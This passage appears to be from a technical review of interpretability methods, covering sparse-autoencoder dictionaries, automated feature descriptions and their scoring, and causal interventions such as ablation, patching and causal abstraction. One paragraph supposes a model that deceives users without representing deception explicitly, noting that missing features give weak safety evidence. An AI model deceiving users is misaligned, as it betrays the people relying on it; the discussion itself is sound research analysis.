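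The unstable entries differed between runs, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. For example, one run might describe a plane using north and east, while another uses north-east and north-west. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' suggestion that curved concepts cause some of the disagreement, because many sets of entries can cover the same curve. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the most reproducible entries of several runs. After a little more training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary dictionaries.

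A larger dictionary can also contain entries that a smaller one lacks. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they moved entries from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one. They counted an entry as new if it improved the reconstruction and as a duplicate if it made the reconstruction worse. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. When one of these, which responded to the phrase "make sure", was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose twice as much as the larger one's.

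To test whether entries can be broken down, they trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It had only 2,304 parts and used about four of them to rebuild each entry. The entry for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. So besides splitting features, larger dictionaries also merge simple features into compound ones, as in Smith's blue square. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein entry may contain something that its parts do not.

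Different methods can also disagree. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE entries in a version of Gemma-2-2B. The entry for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, not significantly better than chance. The test cannot show whether the steering vectors or the SAE entries are further from the concepts the model uses.

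Some of this disagreement comes from the SAE's design and may be fixable. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) found in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that the amount of overlap between active entries depends on choices such as whether the encoder and decoder share weights. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that older dictionary-learning algorithms often recover the same dictionary on every run, both in theory and in practice. It identifies several obstacles for SAEs, including the rule that strengths must be positive, which prevents one entry from representing both ends of a direction. Removing these obstacles would make dictionaries reproducible, but would not determine whether coloured shapes should have six entries or nine.

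### Concepts without names

A model may also use concepts that people have no word for. Smith's example is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. It has a clear function but matches nothing in the program's input or output, so people would have to work out its meaning by understanding the procedure it belongs to, rather than from the texts that activate it.

Such concepts are a problem for every approach. Nobody can collect labelled examples of an idea they have not thought of, and the J-lens can only return words. Even if an SAE feature or a neuron captures the concept, a language model asked to describe it may find only a superficial theme in the examples, as with the rhyming words.

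People can sometimes name a concept after finding it. Bhalla and colleagues' grouping method found a previously unidentified shape that tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is. Goodfire reports finding a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease as a curve inside a model trained on epigenomic data. These discoveries do not help with concepts that have no short description in any human language. One reader commenting on Smith's essay noted that current techniques cannot distinguish a model without explicit features from one whose features people cannot interpret.

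### Maps that are useful without being unique

Many researchers accept that dictionaries are not unique but still use them. Two dictionaries can show different things about the same model without either being wrong. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Smith thinks there is considerable evidence that many features are directions, and also considers the search for features worthwhile.

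How much uniqueness matters depends on what a researcher wants to show. If one dictionary out of nine contains a feature for deceiving users, and experiments confirm that it affects what the model does, the finding stands even though the other eight lack that feature. If none of the nine contains one, that is very little evidence that the model has no concept of deceiving users or won't deceive them. Another run might find such a feature, the concept might be spread over entries with unrelated labels, or the model might deceive users without representing deception explicitly. The sceptics' arguments therefore most weaken the case for enumerative safety, which needs a complete catalogue.

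## Are automatically written descriptions of features accurate?

A list of features is of little use until someone works out what each one represents. There are usually far too many for people to do this by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. These descriptions usually identify the right topic, but many are too broad, and they tend to explain what activates a feature better than how the feature affects the model's output.

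### The labelling pipeline

Most researchers still follow the procedure from OpenAI's 2023 project on the neurons of GPT-2. A program runs the model being studied on a large body of text and records where each feature is active. A language model called the explainer reads some of the texts where a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another language model, the scorer, uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the description's score.

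In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions of neurons than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised each description based on how the neuron responded to them. AI agents have since extended this idea.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version of the pipeline for SAE features. They recorded activations on 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave 40 snippets of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. One feature was active in snippets such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Llama described it as active on prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return.

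The choice of snippets affects the description. When the explainer was given only the strongest activations, it wrote concise, specific descriptions that often failed to fit weaker ones. Snippets from the whole range of activations led to descriptions that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be informative. Rare features are a separate problem, because the explainer needs examples of text that activates them. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent were not active anywhere in the 10 million tokens. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1 per cent were inactive.

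Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing descriptions costs $200 per million features. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, separately estimated that describing 1.5 million features in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The gap in quality had also narrowed by 2025, when descriptions by Llama and Claude scored about as well as those written by a person.

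### How researchers score a description

In OpenAI's original method, called simulation, the scorer reads the description and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For example, if the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0 and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 6 and 2, the correlation is 0.94.

Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that take less compute and measure only whether a scorer can tell when the feature is active, not how strongly. In detection, the scorer reads whole texts and judges which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A description that names the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so the researchers recommend using both.

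They also proposed intervention scoring, which tests whether a description fits a feature's effect on the output. They change the feature's activation while the model writes, and measure how much more probable the description seems to a scorer that has read the result:

score = average log p(description | altered text) − average log p(description | ordinary text)

If the log-probability is −20 after the altered text and −23 after the ordinary text, the score is 3. A very strong edit could make the model repeat a single word, which would be easy to describe. The researchers therefore compare only edits that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

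The table gives the cost of four scores and how closely each matched human ratings of 81 descriptions. Embedding similarity compares a numerical summary of the description with numerical summaries of the texts.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding similarity | $50 | 0.32 |

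Scores that agree with human ratings can still vary widely between runs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing the source of the texts, the random sample, the explainer or the wording of the description. Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, and even paraphrasing a description altered the scores enough to change how the features ranked.

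For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random sample of texts accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 per cent. Average scores were much more stable than those of individual features. For every scoring method except fuzzing, the ten best features on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would. A feature that scores highly in a single run may therefore have done so largely by luck. A small difference in average scores is also weak evidence that one type of SAE is more interpretable than another.

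### A description that is too broad

Suppose a feature responds to citrus fruit, but the explainer has described it as "fruit". We can test the description on ten texts.

| Text | Fits "fruit" | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| a slice of lemon | yes | yes |
| fresh orange juice | yes | yes |
| lime in the curry | yes | yes |
| marmalade on toast | no | yes |
| a warm apple pie | yes | no |
| banana bread | yes | no |
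| a bowl of cherries | yes | no |
| the train to Leeds | no | no |
| a new tax form | no | no |
| snow on the roof | no | no |

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, which is 3/6 = 0.50. Recall is the share of activating texts that fit the description, which is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

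Replacing the apple pie, the banana bread and the cherries with three random texts that do not mention fruit raises precision to 3/3 = 1 and F1 to 0.86, although the description is the same. The scores rise because the new test contains no text that could show that "fruit" is too broad.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed that OpenAI's simulation score had this weakness. The score was calculated from ten texts per neuron, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1 per cent of texts contain "2001", there is about a 5 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵) that at least one of the five random texts does. The description will therefore usually get a perfect score, even though half of what it covers is wrong.

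Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each description, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for texts that activated the neuron and checked whether those fitted the description. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

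Randomly assigned descriptions had an F1 of zero, so the real ones did contain information. But among these top-scoring descriptions, the correlation between F1 and OpenAI's score was −0.1, so an even higher score did not indicate a more accurate description. The test was strict in counting any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI's explainer had worked from strong activations. Strong activations are also where neurons have most of their influence, at least in the newer model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

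Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. For a neuron described as responding to years, they could give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value on a prompt about another year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to match the other prompt. They found little or no such effect in the neurons they tested. The descriptions may still be accurate about what activates the neurons. A model may represent a year across many neurons, in which case changing one would have very little effect. Huang and colleagues also doubted that single neurons were the right unit of analysis.

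### Structured descriptions

Ordinary prose adds vagueness, since "between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include the end years. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had the explainer write in a small formal language instead. A "symbol" matches an exact string such as "color", a "lexeme" also matches forms such as "coloring", and a "field" matches any member of a category, such as "red" or "blue" for colours. The explainer can combine these units or restrict them to a context, so a description of colour words in politics would cover "Green Party" but not "green apple".

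In tests on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, structured descriptions were about as accurate as prose ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two prose methods. For one feature that responded to the number 54, the prose description included speculation about years, times and events, while the structured one gave only the string "54".

Boggust and colleagues also point out that the kind of test affects which errors matter. Slightly broad descriptions score better on tests that check whether known texts fit a description. Slightly narrow ones score better when a language model writes new texts from the description, because a broad description such as "fruit" would lead the model to write about apples, which leave the citrus feature inactive.

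### Describing a feature from its direction alone

A language model can also be trained to describe features without searching a corpus for example texts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to describe an SAE feature from its direction. They scale the direction to a fifth of the typical length of the model's activations at layer 16, add it to those activations, and ask for a description. Training updates only the later layers, using up to 48,000 existing descriptions that a language model had judged to be specific and well supported.

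The researchers used another language model to judge whether each new description agreed with the existing one from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. All the test features had passed a quality check.

| Test features | Before training | After 1,500 examples | After 48,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the whole dictionary, ordinary quality check | 1.6% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| From the whole dictionary, stricter check | 1.2% | 41.3% | 56.1% |
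| From the start of the dictionary, stricter check | 2.5% | 74.0% | 80.5% |

The model did best on features from the start of the dictionary. In a nested dictionary like this one, early features tend to represent more general concepts. Agreement was also substantial for a second dictionary trained on the same layer, so the model had learned more than how to label one dictionary. Smaller versions of Gemma did much worse on their own features.

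Meng and colleagues caution that a description can agree with the reference and still be incorrect, because the reference descriptions came from the ordinary pipeline and may be wrong. For one feature, the reference was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever". The strongest activations were consistently on the word "forever", so the new description was more precise. But the model also learned from descriptions like the references and may repeat their errors. Somebody has to check its descriptions against other evidence, as with the confabulated details in descriptions by natural language autoencoders.

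### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A description based on activating texts can be accurate but leave out what the feature does, as with the Llama neuron that promotes the name "John". Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple theme. Across the features they tested, fuzzing scores and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated. Some features that seem uninterpretable from their inputs may therefore be easy to describe by their effects.

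*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to write feature descriptions. It scores inputs and outputs separately. On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the scores averaged 77.5 for inputs and 69.0 for outputs over four training runs.

Researchers can also use the weights, without any texts, to estimate what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares an SAE feature's encoder weights with the model's starting vectors for tokens to find words that should activate the feature. It compares the feature's direction with the model's output vectors to find words that the feature should promote. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promoted "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

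The researchers counted a feature as having a clear word meaning if its top ten words had similar spellings and vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on few words. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models qualified by the measure based on promoted words. This share depends on cut-offs that the researchers chose by inspecting examples, but a language model that did not know the results mostly agreed with their classification.

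In Llama-3.1-8B, which uses different vectors for reading and predicting tokens, features in early layers mostly had clear input words, while more than half of those in the last layer had clear output words. A description method that uses only outputs would therefore miss most of the information available about Llama's early features.

Liu and Deng checked the predicted effects by removing features while the models ran and measuring the change in the score of each feature's top output word. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, removing a feature with a clear word meaning had a larger effect than removing a similar-sized feature without one. The word lists therefore predict real effects for these features. Many of the other features may have effects that no word list could describe, such as changing which earlier positions receive attention.

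A description of a feature's effect may be accurate in one context but not in another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Across three types of SAE on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, they found few features with a single consistent effect.

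Researchers have distinguished value-like features, which are tied to particular information, from pointer-like features, which support an operation. Features that help the model recall which country a city is in are value-like. To find pointer-like features, the researchers used tasks such as copying the word that followed a sequence of random words when that sequence appears again. A feature that supports copying might promote "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in the next, so its effects have no common theme. A description such as "continues a repeated sequence" could still be correct, but the explainer would have to recognise the operation rather than look for a shared topic.

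Value-like features had more regular effects, but these effects still usually varied in several ways. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can have a clear description and influence the output without being a reliable way to steer the model.

### High scores on a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, in some versions keeping the trained token vectors. They trained SAEs on the activations of both sets of models, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection.

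The scores were often similar, though they differed more in the smallest models. In a control, the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and scores fell to about the level of chance. In the random networks, the same word still usually entered as the same vector. An SAE can find that regularity, and a description such as "the word 'river'" would then be accurate.

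The scores for these descriptions were therefore correct, and the descriptions were mostly of simple features. In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, but the scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing results with a random network and measuring how abstract the features are. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

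Later work has looked for checks that do distinguish trained models from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues again found high detection scores on a GPT-2 with random weights, but that model's features did not reappear when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. In the trained GPT-2, features that reappeared in nearly every run had higher detection scores than those that almost never did. Reproducibility is therefore a useful second check, though a feature can recur in every run and still have a wrong description.

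Other controls keep the trained model and randomise the SAE. Earlier tests by Korznikov and colleagues showed that partly random dictionaries score almost as well as fully trained ones on automated interpretability. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, however, intervention scoring gave features of a trained SAE higher scores than those of a random one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE features in an image model with concepts that people had labelled in photographs. These matching scores dropped sharply for an untrained SAE, while one existing score rated the untrained SAE above the trained ones. The method needs labelled concepts, so it cannot assess a feature whose concept nobody has labelled.

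As a control, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each group of features that share a label with random groups that have the same number of features in the same layers. If editing the labelled group changes the model's answer as expected from the label, and editing the random groups does not, the number of edited features cannot explain the change.

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as weakly supported if it has been shown to fit only selected texts that activate the feature. A high detection score on new texts is moderate evidence, since it shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, at least in texts like those tested. Stronger evidence requires a test that includes near misses, such as apples for a citrus feature. The description must also distinguish the feature from similar ones, because a phrase like "words related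 to food" might fit hundreds of features. None of these tests shows that the model uses the feature as its description suggests. Researchers can investigate that only by changing the feature and observing the result.

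## Does changing a concept show that the model uses it?

A probe can detect information that a model never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a network can encode linguistic properties that its task does not require.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations at these positions did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. This may be because attention had moved the information to a separate position before the last layer.

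*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models. The study split a probe for true and false statements into SAE features, then removed some of those features to see whether the model's behaviour changed. It changed in 17.6 per cent of cases when the features were chosen partly by how active they were, nearly three times as often as when the features closest to the probe's direction were chosen.

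Whether a model uses a representation also matters to philosophers who ask whether language models have beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss one proposal in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Under this proposal, a representation counts as a belief only if it is accurate, fits with the model's other representations, occurs across topics, and normally helps to produce the output. A probe alone cannot test the last condition.

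To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the model's activations. If the output then changes as predicted, they have shown that the edit can cause that change. They need more evidence to show that the model ordinarily uses the concept to produce such outputs.

### Ablation, activation patching and steering

Ablation removes a feature or component. Researchers set its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated text, and measure what changes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment that removed information such as parts of speech from a model's activations. Removing some of the information that probes could read accurately had little effect on the model's performance.

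Activation patching replaces a model's activation on one input with its value on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves a component's activation on that prompt and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

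Researchers can also patch a single direction. If a is the activation from the Eiffel Tower run, b is the one from the Colosseum run, and v is a direction of length 1, then:

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b)v

With v = (1, 0), a = (4, 1) and b = (2, 3), the result is (4, 3). The score along v comes from the Eiffel Tower run and everything else from the Colosseum run.

Steering adds a vector at a strength the researcher chooses, which the model may never produce on its own. The three tests therefore support different conclusions.

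| Test and result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation makes the output worse | The feature is necessary in this context | The edit did general damage |
| Ablation changes nothing | The model can do without the feature here | Another component took over |
| Patching gives the other input's answer | The feature's value is sufficient to change the answer in this context | The edit worked through a route the model does not normally use |
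| Steering gives the intended behaviour | The vector can produce the behaviour | The model normally produces it in another way |

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a language direction reliably changed which language several models wrote in, but removing the direction did not completely erase the language's identity. The direction was sufficient to switch languages but not necessary for representing them, so the models must also represent language elsewhere.

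Ablation often causes general damage to a model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors that language models make on medical questions. Removing a direction associated with one kind of error lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The researchers estimated that 88 per cent of that direction's signal was shared with computation needed for the task, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the model needed the intended concept.

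### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested which happens.

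They began by building a replacement model, where a transcoder with 30 million features replaces the MLP neurons. They copied the attention patterns from the original model's run and added error terms for what the transcoder did not reproduce on this prompt. From this they calculated an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, and its links are estimates of how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They removed the nodes and links that contributed little and manually grouped features with related meanings.

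In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group together activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut alongside this two-step path.

The graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as Claude by different steps, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers inhibited each group of features in Claude by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", Claude gave words that were not capitals.

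They then repeated the analysis with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of features for California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this answer. Changing the state was enough to change the capital on this prompt, although the memorised link may still contribute when nobody intervenes.

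The swap doesn't rule out the possibility that the "California" features promote "Sacramento" whatever the question. Asking for the state's largest city after the same swap would test this. In its later J-space experiments, Anthropic similarly asked several questions about a swapped country.

The method also guaranteed some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions. Lindsey and colleagues held activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer had to match the graph's direct links. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

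### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns the logic of the Dallas swap into a formal standard. The hypothesis is a small program with named variables, together with a map that assigns a part of the network's activations to each variable. For any two inputs, a base and a source, the following must hold:

network's output on the base, with part V taken from the source = program's output on the base, with variable V taken from the source

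*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that makes the standard easy to see. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A program could first calculate whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then compare L and R.

| Input | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A A, B C | yes | no | no |
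| Source: D E, F F | no | yes | no |
| Base, with L taken from the source | no | no | yes |

The program predicts "yes" after the swap, although neither input leads to "yes" by itself. A patch that only carried over the source's answer would fail this test.

Researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted answer, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. To find which part of the activations to swap, they often use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space that maximizes this accuracy.

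*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is represented. A stricter version of the standard therefore gives each variable a separate block of units. Other researchers have also shown that several different programs can fit the same network.

### Components that compensate for ablation

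An ablation can have little effect even when the model normally relies on the component, because later layers can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters while it recalled facts. In one example, they ablated attention in layer 18, and attention in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less.

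Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation when they ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next word with how much that score fell after ablating the head. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

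Part of this repair, possibly 30 per cent, comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it calculates its word scores. Suppose the correct word scores 10, and one head contributes 0.5 of that. If removing the head shrinks the stream enough that the rescaling multiplies everything by an extra 1.02, the score becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has responded.

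Self-repair is usually incomplete and varies from one token to the next. Sometimes it overcorrects, and the model does better without the head. Researchers therefore cannot apply a fixed correction to ablation results. They can measure the head's direct contribution as well, or ablate the suspected backup along with the head.

Patching a single component can also miss information that many components carry together. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) report that patching one attention head in a layer changed none of GPT-2's answers on one task, but patching the heads together changed some.

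### Dormant pathways

Patching can also make a component seem to matter when it does not. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

hidden units: (x, 0, x)

output: 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is zero on every input. The third carries the input to the output.

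Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching adds (2, 2, 0) to the first activation, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would also have given 5, but this patch left the third unit at 1. It used the variation in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second unit.

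The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position the repeated name occupies, and that heads in later layers use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing, yet distributed alignment search found a direction in it that seemed to carry the signal.

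The MLP layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space are disconnected from the output. The researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched again. They measured how much each patch reduced the log-odds of "Mary" against "John". A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the preference reversed on average.

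| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a similar check. The researchers found misleading directions even in an MLP with random weights, which suggests that most MLP layers between two communicating components contain one. The same mechanism helps explain why researchers can rewrite a fact by editing a layer that does not appear to store it, so a successful edit does not show where the fact was stored.

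Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part, and apply the check to the toy network's third unit, which does carry the signal. With the disconnected part of that unit's direction removed, the patch moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the third unit would count as an illusion. This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, the output reaches 5, but the same happens with the misleading direction. Either way, the check doesn't distinguish the misleading direction from the third unit.

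Wu and colleagues also consider changing 4.2 per cent of answers a failure to find anything, compared with about 85 per cent in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that models often combine several weak signals, and that three components this strong would reliably change the answer. But a large percentage reduction in the log-odds can be trivial if the initial preference was slight. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent halves the log-odds.

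The criticism of the experiments on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each of those directions on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, so it might work for no other pair. Training on many examples and testing on separate ones, as Wu and colleagues call for, would expose a direction that fits only one pair, but a direction that acts through a dormant pathway could still work on new examples. In the toy network, a more direct warning sign is that no input produces the patched activation (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is always zero without the patch.

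### Activations outside their normal range

Many interventions produce activations that the model would never produce itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric reason. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

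They found such shifts when patching along a difference of means, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and using distributed alignment search, all of which are common methods. They also cite experiments by Lindsey and colleagues that multiplied feature values by up to 15. A shift does not by itself make a conclusion wrong. If it has no effect on later layers, it does not undermine a claim about the output. It does harm if it activates a hidden pathway, or if the model gives the expected answer on the tested prompts but now behaves differently on others.

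Grant and colleagues propose training the map with a penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the shift away from natural activations without making the interventions less accurate. They describe the penalty as an initial step because it discourages all shifts and does not identify the harmful ones.

### Maps that fit almost any program

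In causal abstraction, the map between program and network can be misleading. Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, one can map any network that solves a task to any program for that task.

The proof assumes, among other things, that every input gives a different activation and that for every output there is an activation that produces it. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activation, calculate the program's answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

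They showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. Using sentences like those about Mary and John, they tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters against a program with one inner variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. On the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability and came close to perfect only after full training.

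This favours linear maps, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers who allow only linear maps cannot use their results as evidence that concepts are linear. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they too may perform part of the task themselves.

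Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that it will work on inputs outside its training data.

### Controls

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a feature plays a role in a mechanism. For stronger evidence, they want tests of alternative pathways and controls for reconstruction error. They also recommend running the whole procedure without changing the feature (a null edit), using replacement values that occur naturally, and measuring effects the edit should not have.

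Comparing an edit with random vectors of the same size tests whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* compared its edits with random sets of features and also checked that the edited model still wrote coherently. Random controls cannot rule out a dormant pathway. Distributed alignment search selects a direction because it changes the answer, and a random direction of the same length will rarely change it, whether or not the model normally uses the selected direction.

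Another safeguard is to fix the prediction in advance. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before they measured the effects of any edit. If they had named the groups afterwards, they could have chosen labels to fit the results. The swap to California also tested a specific prediction, since many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin" but few would make it output "Sacramento".

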